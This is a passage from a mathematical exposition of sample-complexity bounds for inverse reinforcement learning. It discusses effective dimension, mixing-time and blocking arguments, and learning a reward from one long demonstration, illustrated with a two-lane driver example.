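The data enter only through $\hat\phi$, the average feature return. Let $\theta_\star$ be the minimiser that infinitely many demonstrations would give. If the demonstrator follows the best policy for some reward in the class, $\theta_\star$ is that reward's weights. Otherwise, $\theta_\star$ is the closest fit in the class, and the theorem still holds.

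Once $n$ is large enough, the theorem gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)^\top H_\star(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)\;\lesssim\;\frac{d_\star\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{B_\phi^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{\lambda_\star n^2},\qquad d_\star=\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma^E H_\star^{-1}\big).$$

Here $\Sigma^E$ is the covariance matrix of the demonstrator's feature return, and the matrix $H_\star$ measures the curvature of the loss at $\theta_\star$. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $B_\phi$ is an upper bound on the length of the feature-return vector, and $\lambda_\star$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H_\star$, which is the curvature in the flattest direction. The effective dimension is $d_\star$. For large $n$ the first term dominates, so the squared error falls in proportion to $d_\star/n$.

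Correlation between the steps is inside $\Sigma^E$. Writing $\phi_t$ for the features at step $t$ and expanding the covariance of their sum gives

$$\Sigma^E=\sum_{t}\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_t)+\sum_{t\neq u}\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_t,\phi_u).$$

This is the double sum from the variance formula, now for several features at once and without the division by $T^2$. In the two-lane example, the number of steps in the right lane has variance 905, of which 50 comes from the variances of single steps and 855 from the covariances between different steps. If the driver never left the starting lane, the variance would be 10,000. If the driver switched lanes with probability 0.99 at each step, it would be about 0.6. The theorem applies to all three cases. It does not require mixing, which means that correlations fade as the lag grows, because each trajectory enters as a single vector whose covariance includes any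 correlation between steps. It also does not require stationarity.

Independence between trajectories does its work in one step of the proof. The estimated loss differs from the loss with infinite data only by a linear tilt, $\theta\cdot(\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}[\phi(\tau)])$. Close to $\theta_\star$ the loss is curved enough that the error in the weights, measured with $H_\star$, is at most $1/(1-e^{-1})\approx 1.6$ times the error in $\hat\phi$, measured with $H_\star^{-1}$. For independent trajectories, the expected square of that second error is

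$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}[\phi(\tau)])^\top H_\star^{-1}(\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}[\phi(\tau)])\big]=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^EH_\star^{-1})}{n}=\frac{d_\star}{n}.$$

If trajectories were correlated with each other, their covariances would add terms to the right-hand side. The vector version of Bernstein's inequality turns the expected value into a bound that holds with high probability.

### Curvature and the effective dimension

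The curvature matrix has a concrete meaning. Let $A_t$ be the difference that the action at step $t$ makes to the expected feature total from then on, compared with the policy's average action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that

$$H_\star=\frac1\beta\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[A_tA_t^\top\big],$$

with the expectation taken under the best policy for $\theta_\star$. If choices have a large effect on a feature, a small change in its weight changes the behaviour noticeably, and the loss curves steeply in that direction. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this curvature as the information that an environment provides about the reward. It is zero in directions that behaviour cannot reveal, such as adding the same amount to all five lane weights in the highway example. The theorem assumes that there are no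 such directions, but the proof also works after projecting them out.

The two-lane driver can serve as a small test of the theorem. Suppose the driver chooses at each step whether to stay or change, and the car always obeys. One feature counts the decisions to stay and another counts the steps in the right lane. A weight of $\beta\log 19\approx 2.94\beta$ on staying and 0 on the right lane makes a stay probability of 0.95 the best policy. For the staying feature, $\Sigma^E$ has the entry $200\times0.95\times0.05=9.5$ and $H_\star$ has $9.5/\beta$. For the lane feature the entries are 905 and $880/\beta$. The off-diagonal entries vanish by symmetry, so

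$$d_\star=\beta\Big(\frac{9.5}{9.5}+\frac{905}{880}\Big)\approx 2.03\,\beta.$$

The general result behind this number is that $d_\star=\beta d$ when the model is correctly specified and the dynamics, including the starting state, are deterministic. To prove it, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split the deviation of the feature return from its mean into one contribution per action and one per chance event in the environment. Each contribution has mean zero given what came before it (a martingale difference), so the cross terms average to zero. This leaves $\Sigma^E=\Sigma_{\text{act}}+\Sigma_{\text{dyn}}$, where the first term comes from the demonstrator's choices and the second from the environment. With a correct model the first term equals $\beta H_\star$, and the trace of $\beta H_\star H_\star^{-1}$ is $\beta d$. In the two-lane example, the random starting lane accounts for 25 of the 905,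 so $d_\star$ is $2.03\beta$ instead of $2\beta$. Unpredictable traffic would increase $d_\star$ further.

Longer trajectories help even though neither $T$ nor the correlation appears in $\beta d$, because the theorem measures the error in units of $H_\star$, which grows with $T$. By classical large-sample theory, 100 trajectories give a standard error of about $0.032\beta$ for the staying weight and $0.0034\beta$ for the lane weight. The staying weight's error is what 20,000 independent coin flips would give, so each decision is as informative about that weight as an independent observation, even though the sample size in the bound is the number of trajectories.

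If the driver changed lanes with probability one half, successive lane readings would be independent and the standard error of the lane weight would be about $0.014\beta$. More surprisingly, the correlation that makes the time share 18 times as variable makes the estimate of this weight about four times as precise. A driver who tends to stay in a lane remains there for 20 steps on average, so even a slight preference for the right lane would substantially change the share of time spent there. This greater sensitivity to the weight more than offsets the extra noise in the observed share.

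For misspecified models and random dynamics, the only general bound is $d_\star\le B_\phi^2/\lambda_\star$. It holds because the variances of the feature return sum to at most $B_\phi^2$, and $H_\star^{-1}$ magnifies them by at most $1/\lambda_\star$. The bound can be very loose. With the staying feature alone, it is $200^2\beta/9.5\approx 4{,}200\beta$, while the true value of $d_\star$ is $\beta$.

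### How many trajectories before the bound applies

The curvature of the loss changes with the weights, and the argument works only where it stays close to $H_\star$. The sample therefore has to be large enough to place $\hat\theta$ in that region. Up to a constant, this burn-in condition is

$$n\;\gtrsim\;\frac{B_A\log(1/\delta)}{\beta\lambda_\star}\max\Big\{\frac{B_A d_\star}{\beta},\,B_\phi\Big\},$$

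where $B_A$ limits the length of $\sum_t A_t$ along any trajectory. One can take $B_A=2B_\phi$ with deterministic dynamics and $2TB_\phi$ in general. Because $B_\phi$ may itself grow in proportion to $T$, the requirement can contain the fourth power of the trajectory length, offset by any growth in the curvature. Villin and colleagues have an explicit fourth power in the corresponding condition for a learner who chooses each new environment in the light of earlier demonstrations.

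With the staying feature alone and the constants from the proof, the burn-in condition requires about 1.2 million trajectories at 95% confidence. But the estimate in this case is $\beta$ times the log-odds of staying, and 100 trajectories are enough to determine it well. The burn-in is a worst-case requirement of the proof and is unnecessary in this example. Villin and colleagues likewise found that their method performed well after a much shorter initial phase than their theorem requires. Another version of the 2026 theorem avoids the burn-in but includes extra factors that grow with the size of the features and weights.

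### The lower bound and the older rates

For deterministic dynamics and a correct model, no method can improve on the upper bound's scaling. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for large enough $n$, every estimator has some reward in the class for which its squared error is at least $c\,\beta d/n$ with probability at least one half. This holds even if the learner knows in advance that the true weights lie in a particular, arbitrarily small neighbourhood. The proof places at least $8^d$ rewards in such a neighbourhood, far enough apart to count as different but too close to be told apart reliably from $n$ trajectories. The upper and lower bounds scale the same way, but $c$ is about 0.00014, so they differ widely in size.

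Under random dynamics the bounds can also differ in scaling, because $\Sigma_{\text{dyn}}$ can raise $d_\star$ above $\beta d$. The min-max method matches total feature counts, which depend partly on the driver's luck with traffic. Maximum likelihood uses only the actions given the states, so this luck doesn't affect its effective dimension, which stays at $d$ (equivalent to $\beta d$ after rescaling the loss). But its loss need not be convex. In a two-step example from the paper, the loss is 1.29 at one reward, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between, so a search that only moves downhill may miss the minimum. It is an open question whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally feasible under random dynamics.

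Older results, including Syed and Schapire's and *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), bound the excess loss only at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, by controlling the sampling error uniformly over all rewards in the class. The newer proof uses the curvature of the loss. In one dimension, take a loss $hx^2/2$ and let sampling noise tilt it by $-\varepsilon x$. The minimum moves to $x=\varepsilon/h$, where the true loss is $\varepsilon^2/(2h)$. A tilt of order $n^{-1/2}$ therefore raises the true loss by only order $1/n$. Four times as many trajectories cut the bound on excess loss to a quarter, while the older bound only halves. The same $1/n$ rate holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the learned policy's distribution of trajectories is from the demonstrator's.

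The faster rate doesn't carry over to everything a user may care about. The theorem bounds the squared error of the weights, so the error itself still falls as $n^{-1/2}$. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, compare the result with other guarantees for imitation and stress that these use different objectives and assumptions. For the shortfall in score under an unknown reward from the class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour themselves give a bound of the older kind:

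$$\beta\Delta_H+2B_\theta\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^E)\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{4B_\phi\log(2/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

where $B_\theta$ limits the length of the weight vector and $\Delta_H$ is the largest difference in entropy between two policies.

Using the covariance helps even with the lane feature alone, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^E)$ is 905, while a bound based only on the range would have to allow for 10,000. The ratio is about 11, so each trajectory is worth about 11 independent lane readings.

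## Mixing-time bounds and the blocking argument

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound improves with the number of trajectories, so it is of little use to someone who has a single long recording of one driver, where $n=1$ however long the drive lasts. A bound that improves with the length of the recording requires the assumption that what the driver did long ago eventually stops affecting what they do now. Mixing conditions make this assumption precise.

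### How fast the past stops mattering

Take everything recorded up to step $t$, skip ahead $k$ steps, and ask how much knowledge of the past changes the probabilities of what happens from then on. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, measure this with the beta-mixing coefficient

$$\beta(k)=\sup_t\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_A\big|\Pr(A\mid\text{past up to }t)-\Pr(A)\big|\Big],$$

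where $A$ runs over all events from step $t+k$ onwards. The inner supremum picks the future event whose probability the past shifts most, and the expectation averages over possible pasts. A process is beta-mixing if $\beta(k)$ tends to 0 as the gap grows. (The function $\beta(k)$ has nothing to do with the weight $\beta$ on the randomness bonus.)

In a Markov chain, the future depends on the past only through the current state, which makes the coefficient easy to compute. The two-lane driver, who stays in lane with probability 0.95 at each step, is in the same lane $k$ steps later with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,0.9^k$. If the current lane is unknown, each lane has probability $\tfrac12$, so $\beta(k)=\tfrac12\,0.9^k$. This is 0.45 after one step, 0.17 after ten and 0.000013 after a hundred.

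The mixing time summarises the same decay in one number. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) defines $\tau(\varepsilon)$ as the smallest number of steps after which the distributions of the state from any two starting points differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every event. For the two-lane driver, the largest such difference after $k$ steps is $0.9^k$, so the mixing time for $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$ is 14 steps. Two readings 14 steps apart are still clearly correlated, and Zitouni and colleagues point out that approximate independence usually takes several mixing times.

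Many standard models satisfy the condition. In *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data*, Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2023) give as examples stationary Markov chains in which the influence of any starting state decays at a uniform geometric rate, and the stationary Gaussian autoregressive models common in forecasting.

### Yu's blocking argument

Mohri and Rostamizadeh trace the idea of blocking to Sergei Bernstein in 1927, and most later researchers take it from a 1994 paper by Bin Yu. Suppose the two-lane driver makes one continuous drive of 20,000 steps, starting from the long-run distribution, and we again want to estimate the share of time spent in the right lane.

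1. Cut the recording into 200 consecutive blocks of 100 steps.
2. Keep every other block. This leaves 100 blocks, with 100 discarded steps between each and the next.
3. Imagine 100 independent blocks in their place, each with the same internal distribution as the real ones. Steps inside a block stay as correlated as before.
4. Apply an ordinary i.i.d. bound to the averages of the independent blocks.

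By Yu's lemma, the third step changes the probability of any event by at most $(K-1)\,\beta(g)$, where $K$ is the number of kept blocks and $g$ is the number of steps in the gap between them. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, give a short proof for one reading per block, and the same reasoning works for whole blocks. The proof first replaces the last block with an independent copy. The other kept blocks all lie at least $g$ steps earlier, so by the definition of the coefficient, this changes any probability by at most $\beta(g)$. Repeating this for each earlier block in turn makes all the blocks independent after $K-1$ replacements.

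Hoeffding's inequality for the block averages now gives

$$\Pr\big(|\bar x_{\text{kept}}-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2K\varepsilon^2}+(K-1)\,\beta(g).$$

The last term is at most $99\times0.0000133\approx0.0013$. A total failure probability of 5% therefore leaves 4.87% for Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error of 0.136. One hundred separate drives of 200 steps each gave the same margin when each drive counted as one draw. The blocking argument needs only a single drive, but it requires an assumption about how fast the influence of the driver's past behavior fades.

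Using the discarded half does not improve the result. The average over all 20,000 steps is the mean of the odd-block and even-block averages, so it can be off by $\varepsilon$ only if at least one of them is. Allowing for both possible failures widens the margin to 0.149.

### Where the information goes

By the variance formula, the same drive is equivalent to about 1,050 independent readings, which would give a margin of 0.042. The blocking argument counts it as only 100. Most of the loss comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest possible variance of a block average, 0.25. The actual variance is 0.043, so each block is equivalent to about 5.8 independent readings, and the 100 kept blocks to about 580. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from discarding half the recording.

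Shorter blocks would increase the number of kept blocks but also shorten the gaps between them. With blocks of 50 steps, there are 200 kept blocks, and the term added to the failure probability rises to 0.51, which makes the bound useless. In this example, a gap of 100 steps, about seven mixing times, is comfortably long enough.

Keeping less data can give a better bound. Gahtan and Bronstein keep a single reading, called an anchor, from each block. Keeping one reading in every hundred steps discards 99% of the recording, but the resulting 200 anchors lower the margin to 0.097 and add only 0.0026 to the failure probability. The anchors are nearly independent, so they count as about 200 readings, whereas a full block of 100 steps counts as only one in Hoeffding's inequality. But the guarantee then applies to the average over the anchors, which Gahtan and Bronstein note could in principle be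 far from the average over all the data.

### Stability bounds

Blocking is harder to apply to a learned rule than to an average, because the rule depends on the whole sample and removing points to create gaps changes it. Mohri and Rostamizadeh address this by considering only stable algorithms. An algorithm is stable with constant $s$ if replacing one training point changes its loss on any example by at most $s$. For many regularised methods $s$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training points, so removing a gap of $g$ points changes the loss by only about $g/m$. They can then apply Yu's lemma to the remaining blocks.

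Earlier work had assumed that test points are independent of the training sample, which is odd for a time series, where the next point follows directly from the last. Mohri and Rostamizadeh instead define the error conditionally on the sample, and show that the errors under the two definitions differ by at most $gs+\beta(g)M$ on average, where $M$ is the largest possible loss.

The resulting rates are slow. If $\beta(k)$ falls like $k^{-r}$ and $s$ like $1/m$, the bound falls like $m^{-1/4+1/(2(r+1))}$. With $r=3$ this is $m^{-1/8}$, so halving the bound takes 256 times as much data. The bound can also be too large to be informative. For the two-lane drive with blocks and gaps of 100 steps, losses between 0 and 1, and a rule that ignores the data ($s=0$), it is 2.2, more than the largest possible loss. The proof assigns the maximum loss to every discarded point, which contributes 0.5. The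 other 1.7 is large mostly because the theorem adds up squared effects as if there were 20,000 independent blocks. Using the actual number, 100, would reduce this part to 0.12.

Their other main result uses a stricter condition, φ-mixing, which considers the worst past instead of the average one. It relies on an inequality by Leonid Kontorovich and Kavita Ramanan that replaces the line in Hoeffding's proof without any blocks. For an average of $m$ readings between 0 and 1 it gives

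$$\Pr\big(|\bar x-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(\frac{-2m\varepsilon^2}{\big(1+2\sum_k\varphi(k)\big)^2}\right).$$

For the symmetric two-lane chain, $\varphi(k)$ equals $\beta(k)$, and the bracketed term is $1+2\times4.5=10$. The 20,000 steps count as 200 independent draws, with a margin of 0.096 and no extra failure probability. The count of 200 is twice what whole blocks give but a fifth of what the variance formula gives.

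### Moving the mixing time into a smaller term

If Hoeffding's inequality causes most of the loss, an inequality that uses the variance should recover it. This is the starting point of both papers by Ziemann and colleagues. Let the kept part of the recording contain $n$ steps in independent blocks of length $a$, with every reading within $b$ of its mean, and let $v_a$ be the variance of a block's sum divided by $a$. Bernstein's inequality, in the form used earlier for trajectories, gives

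$$|\bar x-\mu|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2v_a\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2ba\log(2/\delta)}{n}.$$

The block length multiplies only the second term, which falls like $1/n$. The first term contains $v_a$, which reflects the correlation between steps and hardly changes once the blocks are long. For the two-lane driver, $v_a$ is 4.3 at $a=100$ and approaches 4.75, which is 19 times the variance of one reading. If the steps were independent, $v_a$ would equal the variance of one reading for every block length, and blocking would not increase the first term.

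With the 100 kept blocks, the two terms are 0.057 and 0.037. Their sum is well below the 0.136 from Hoeffding's inequality, but the second term is still large. With a hundred times as many steps and blocks of 150, the terms shrink to 0.0057 and 0.0006. The blocks have to be slightly longer because each additional gap adds to the failure probability, but for a process that mixes geometrically, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

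Extending this from one average to a whole class of candidate functions is harder. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, explain that simply adding up failure probabilities brings the block length back into the main term. For candidates close to the best one the variance is small, and the second term catches up with the first unless the extreme values shrink as well. Their theorem covers any function $\hat f$ that minimises the average squared error on the sample. For a class with $d$ parameters it says that, once $n$ is large enough,

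$$\mathbb{E}\big\|\hat f(X)-f_\star(X)\big\|^2\;\lesssim\;V\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $X$ is a fresh input, $f_\star$ is the best function in the class and $V$ is a variance that includes the correlations. The mixing time affects only how large $n$ must be. In the simplest case, bounded linear regression with a correct model, this minimum sample size grows with the square of the block length.

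The theorem has several conditions:

- The data are stationary and mix fast enough.
- The loss is the squared error.
- The class is weakly sub-Gaussian, meaning that a function that is small in mean square cannot have very large extremes. Finite classes qualify if their functions have light tails, as do bounded smooth functions and linear functions of well-behaved inputs.
- The class is either convex, so that it contains every weighted average of two of its members, or realisable, meaning that its best member is the true conditional mean of the target.

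The 2023 paper by Ziemann and colleagues proves the corresponding result for linear regression, and it does not require the data to be stationary.

Most reward-learning losses fail the second condition. Maximum likelihood uses the logarithm of the action probabilities, which also has no lower limit when the model assigns a probability near zero to the demonstrator's action. The min-max loss isn't a squared error either. Belomestny and colleagues use least squares, but only after estimating the demonstrator's policy, so the theorem could cover at most part of their procedure.

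This problem is avoidable when the reward is linear. The min-max loss uses the data only through the average feature values, and an average is a least-squares estimate, since it is the constant $c$ that minimises $\sum_t(x_t-c)^2$. The class of constants is convex, and a constant function has no extreme values, so the remaining conditions on the class also hold. One long stationary recording therefore gives feature averages at the rate the variance formula predicts, and the curvature of the loss converts their error into an error in the weights. This argument applies when the demonstrator's reward concerns long-run averages, but demonstrations with a definite beginning and end require estimating a different quantity.

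### Measuring dependence in practice

All these bounds contain a mixing coefficient or a mixing time that somebody has to supply. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it while training simulated robots by reinforcement learning. Their bound concerns the expected return of a policy drawn at random from a learned distribution. With $T$ independent trajectories of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, it subtracts from the observed return a margin of

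$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\tau_{\min}}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{2t}},\qquad C=\log\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}+\mathrm{KL}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learned distribution from a distribution chosen beforehand. The sum is close to $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ for long trajectories. The factor $\tau_{\min}$ is the minimum of $\tau(\varepsilon)\big(1+\tfrac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\big)^2$ over $0\le\varepsilon<1$.

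They estimate $\tau_{\min}$ from how quickly the autocorrelation of the rewards decays, cross-check it against features of the state, and keep the largest value seen so far. An overestimate only loosens the bound, but an underestimate makes it too tight. The autocorrelation time also differs from $\tau_{\min}$, which is at least 4 even for independent data. For the two-lane driver, the autocorrelation time is 19 and $\tau_{\min}$ is about 59, so using 19 in the formula would make the margin too narrow by a factor of almost 1.8.

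To test robustness, Zitouni and colleagues fixed the mixing time at values from 1 to 1,000 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. Larger values gave looser certificates, though they judged the certificate at 1,000 still meaningful. The test shows how much a cautious choice loosens the certificate, but it can't show which value was right, since nobody knows the task's true mixing time.

A simpler alternative is to treat each discounted return as a single draw, as Abbeel and Ng did, because the $T$ trajectories are independent. This replaces $\tau_{\min}/(1-\gamma^2)$ with roughly $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the mixing-time bound is tighter only if $\tau_{\min}$ is below about 200. When $\tau_{\min}$ is 1,000, its margin is more than twice as wide as that of the simpler bound.

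Gahtan and Bronstein asked how dependence affects learning when the amount of information stays the same. They trained temporal convolutional networks, which predict the next value of a series from a window of recent values (here 32), on artificial series in which each value is $\rho$ times the previous one plus noise. $N$ steps of such a series give about as much information about its mean as $N(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent readings, so they adjusted the lengths to give series with different $\rho$ the same effective sample size. At an effective size of 2,000, the series with $\rho=0.2$ had 3,000 steps and the one with $\rho=0.8$ had 18,000. They ran all 288 combinations of four values of $\rho$, six effective sizes, four network depths and three random seeds.

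At the effective size of 2,000, the gap between test and training error averaged 0.074 for $\rho=0.2$ and 0.018 for $\rho=0.8$, over 12 runs each. Gahtan and Bronstein conclude that strong dependence can help when effective size is equal, and report $p<0.001$ with an effect size of about 1.5. But their published means and standard deviations (the latter 0.081 and 0.036) imply weaker evidence, with $p\approx0.045$ and an effect size of about 0.9. They also used the test error to decide when to stop training, so the test data weren't fully separate from training.

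The matching can be read differently, because this effective sample size applies to the mean of the series. The networks had to predict the next value, and for that task every step brings fresh noise, as with the driver's decisions to stay or change lanes. The longer series therefore contains six times as many examples. If the gap fell in proportion to the raw length, 0.074 would become 0.012, not far from the observed 0.018. This explanation is incomplete, since it predicts equal gaps at equal length, whereas Gahtan and Bronstein report that the gap is then smaller under weak dependence.

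The theoretical bounds in the same experiment were orders of magnitude above the measured gaps, partly because they rely on a small number of anchors. For $\rho=0.8$ and about 18,000 examples, the anchors have to be 78 steps apart to allow for both the overlap of the 32-step windows and the time it takes for dependence in the series to decay. This leaves about 230 anchors, whereas the autocorrelation formula gives an effective sample size of 2,000.

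### Behaviour that does not mix usefully

Many demonstrations end at a goal and stay there. Suppose a driver takes 40 steps to park and the recorder runs for 20,000. The process mixes very well, because the car is soon certain to be parked. But its long-run distribution puts all the weight on the parked car, and the last 19,960 readings contain no information about how to park. If there are two car parks and the driver picks one at random, the long-run process doesn't mix at all. The car never leaves the car park it is in, so $\beta(k)=\tfrac12$ for every $k$. The useful data are repeated parking manoeuvres, each of which is a natural block. If the driver starts afresh every time, the blocks are independent without any mixing condition.

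Some behaviour continues without ever returning to its early states. A cook making an omelette cracks the eggs, whisks them and fries them, once each and in that order. The mixing coefficient in the 2023 paper by Ziemann and colleagues allows the distribution to change over time. For a cook who follows a fixed timetable, this coefficient is zero, because once the time is known, the past adds no information about what the cook will do. The recording still contains only one instance of whisking. Mixing removes the dependence between distant steps, but it adds to the sample size only if those steps are observations of the same thing.

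Periodic behaviour causes the opposite problem. A process that alternates strictly between two states, starting in either with equal probability, also has $\beta(k)=\tfrac12$ at every gap, because the present state determines all later ones. Yet over any even number of steps it spends exactly half the time in each state, so the average has no error. For the earlier example, which switches with probability 0.99, $\beta(k)=\tfrac12\,0.98^k$. Splitting 20,000 steps into blocks of 500 leaves 20 usable blocks and adds 0.0004 to the bound's failure probability, while by the variance formula the average over the recording is about as accurate as one over two million independent readings. For a bus driver on a circular route, it makes more sense to compare complete circuits than to wait until the current stop no longer predicts later ones.

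The hardest problem is that a short recording may contain no trace of the slowest change. Suppose a driver has two modes, city and motorway, and switches between them with probability 1 in 20,000 at each step. In the city, the driver changes lanes as in the two-lane example. A 2,000-step recording that begins in the city has a 90% chance of staying there. The autocorrelation time will then appear to be 19 steps, while the mixing time of the full process is about 14,000. Checking other features of the state doesn't help, because the recording shows them only in the city. No estimator can do better from this recording alone, since a driver who never leaves the city would produce the same one. Twenty independent 2,000-step recordings, each equally likely to begin in either mode, would almost certainly include both. A single recording of the same total length that begins in the city still has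 a 14% chance of never leaving it.

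## Learning a reward from one long demonstration

In the limit, one demonstration is enough. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, study large populations in which each agent responds only to how the others are spread over the states, much as a driver responds to the overall traffic. They assume that under every policy an agent keeps returning to the same states, without a fixed period. The ergodic theorem then guarantees that averages over one trajectory converge to their long-run values:

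$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(s_t,a_t)\;\to\;\mathbb E_{\rho^\star}[\phi]\quad\text{as }T\to\infty,$$

where $\rho^\star$ is the long-run distribution of the demonstrator's states and actions. Among the policies that reproduce these feature averages, the learner picks the one that acts most randomly, and the matching condition determines the reward. One agent's history also reveals how the whole population is spread over the states, but only because the model gives every agent the same policy.

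The theorem does not specify how long the trajectory must be, because Alkır and colleagues assume that the exact long-run averages are known. The driver who rarely switches between city and motorway satisfies their condition, yet a recording of 2,000 steps usually shows only one of the two. For a feature average, the variance formula relates the error to the trajectory length. After 20,000 steps, for example, the two-lane driver's share of time in the right lane has a standard error of 0.015. A finite-sample bound for the reward itself is harder to derive.

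### From a policy to a reward

Belomestny and colleagues prove such a bound for a single recording of $N$ steps, $(S_1,A_1),\dots,(S_N,A_N)$, which they model as one Markov chain. The learner knows the discount factor $\gamma$ and the weight $\lambda$ of the randomness bonus, and proceeds in three steps.

1. Fit a policy by penalised maximum likelihood, which is behaviour cloning with a penalty $\mathcal R(\pi)$ on complicated policies:

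$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\mathcal F}\Big\{-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log\pi(A_n\mid S_n)+\mathcal R(\pi)\Big\}.$$

2. Set $\hat r(s,a)=\lambda\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)$. This is already one of the rewards compatible with $\hat\pi$.
3. All the other compatible rewards differ from $\hat r$ by a term $f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s')\mid s,a]$. Choose the $f$ that makes the sum of $\hat r$ and this term as small as possible in mean square, averaged over $\rho^\star$.

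For the two-lane driver, who stays in lane with probability 0.95, the second step gives $-0.051\lambda$ for staying and $-2.996\lambda$ for changing lanes. By symmetry, the best $f$ is the same in both lanes, so the third step only adds a constant, $0.199\lambda$. The result is $0.147\lambda$ for staying and $-2.797\lambda$ for changing. Behaviour determines only the difference between these two values, $2.94\lambda$, which equals the weight on staying in the earlier test of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem.

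The third step is an orthogonal projection, which never moves two points further apart. If the learner could carry it out exactly, the error in the reward would be at most the error in $\lambda\log\hat\pi$. The statistical problem is therefore entirely in the first step, where the data are single decisions made in correlated states.

### Assumptions and the bound

The theorem has three main assumptions.

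- The chain forgets its starting point at a uniform geometric rate. From any starting pair $(s,a)$, the distribution of the pair $n$ steps later differs from $\rho^\star$ by at most $(1/4)^{\lfloor n/\tau_{\text{mix}}\rfloor}$ on every event, where $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixing time.
- Every policy in the class $\mathcal F$ gives every action a probability of at least $\alpha$, so no single observation can have an unbounded effect on the likelihood.
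- The class is not too large. For every $\varepsilon\le\Lambda$, some set of at most $(\Lambda/\varepsilon)^D$ policies comes within $\varepsilon$ of every policy in $\mathcal F$, in all states and for all actions. $D$ plays the role of the number of parameters.

The starting distribution matters only logarithmically, provided it has a density relative to $\rho^\star$ with a finite mean square. A recording that always starts from the same point of a continuous state space does not meet this condition.

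Let $\mathcal K(\pi)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\pi$'s action probabilities from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits in the long run. Let $\Delta(\mathcal F)$ be the smallest value of $\mathcal K(\pi)+\mathcal R(\pi)$ in the class, which is zero if the class contains the demonstrator's policy and there is no penalty. For $N\ge2\tau_{\text{mix}}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

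$$\|\hat R-R^\star_{\text{LS}}\|^2_{\rho^\star}\;\lesssim\;\lambda^2\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+2\Big)\Big[\Delta(\mathcal F)+\frac{C_N(\delta)\,\tau_{\text{mix}}}{N}\Big].$$

Here $R^\star_{\text{LS}}$ is the reward that the same projection would give if the policy were known exactly, and $C_N(\delta)$ grows like $D\log N+\log(1/\delta)$. The bracketed expression, without the factor in front, also bounds $\mathcal K(\hat\pi)$.

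The mixing time enters through Daniel Paulin's version of Bernstein's inequality for Markov chains, which multiplies the usual variance term by about $16\tau_{\text{mix}}$. Belomestny and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' action probabilities. The variance of this log-ratio is at most a constant times the policies' divergences from the demonstrator, so the noise shrinks as the estimate improves. If the class contains the true policy, the resulting inequality is $\mathcal K\lesssim\sqrt{r\mathcal K}+r$ with $r=C_N(\delta)\tau_{\text{mix}}/N$, which gives $\mathcal K\lesssim r$. Without the link between variance and error, the bound would shrink only like $\sqrt r$.

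### How to read $N/\tau_{\text{mix}}$

The two-lane driver's mixing time is 14 steps, so a recording of 20,000 steps gives $N/\tau_{\text{mix}}\approx1{,}430$. The bound depends on this ratio, so a driver whose behaviour mixes twice as slowly needs a recording twice as long for the same guarantee. The ratio understates the number of independent observations, because this driver's 20,000 decisions are independent of one another. Paulin's inequality nevertheless allows for a variance $16\times14=224$ times as large as under independence.

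The constants in the bound are also too large to be useful here. Suppose the learner estimates a separate probability of staying for each lane, with $\alpha=0.01$ and no penalty. The expected value of $\mathcal K(\hat\pi)$ is about $1/N=0.00005$. At 95% confidence, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 39, although the divergence can't exceed $\log100\approx4.6$ at this $\alpha$. The theorem is useful for comparing how the error depends on different quantities, but it gives no useful guarantee for the reward learned from this drive.

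For smooth problems the bound becomes more concrete. Suppose the state has $d$ coordinates between 0 and 1 and each action's long-run value is a function of the state with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives, and unrelated to the earlier uses of this letter). The values of different actions in the same state must also stay within a fixed range of each other. Belomestny and colleagues fit the policy with sparse neural networks. To bring the values within $\varepsilon$ of the truth takes about $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ parameters per action, so the two parts of the error are of order

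$$\varepsilon^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|A|\,\tau_{\text{mix}}}{N}\,\varepsilon^{-d/\beta},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Making them equal gives, up to logarithms, a squared error of order

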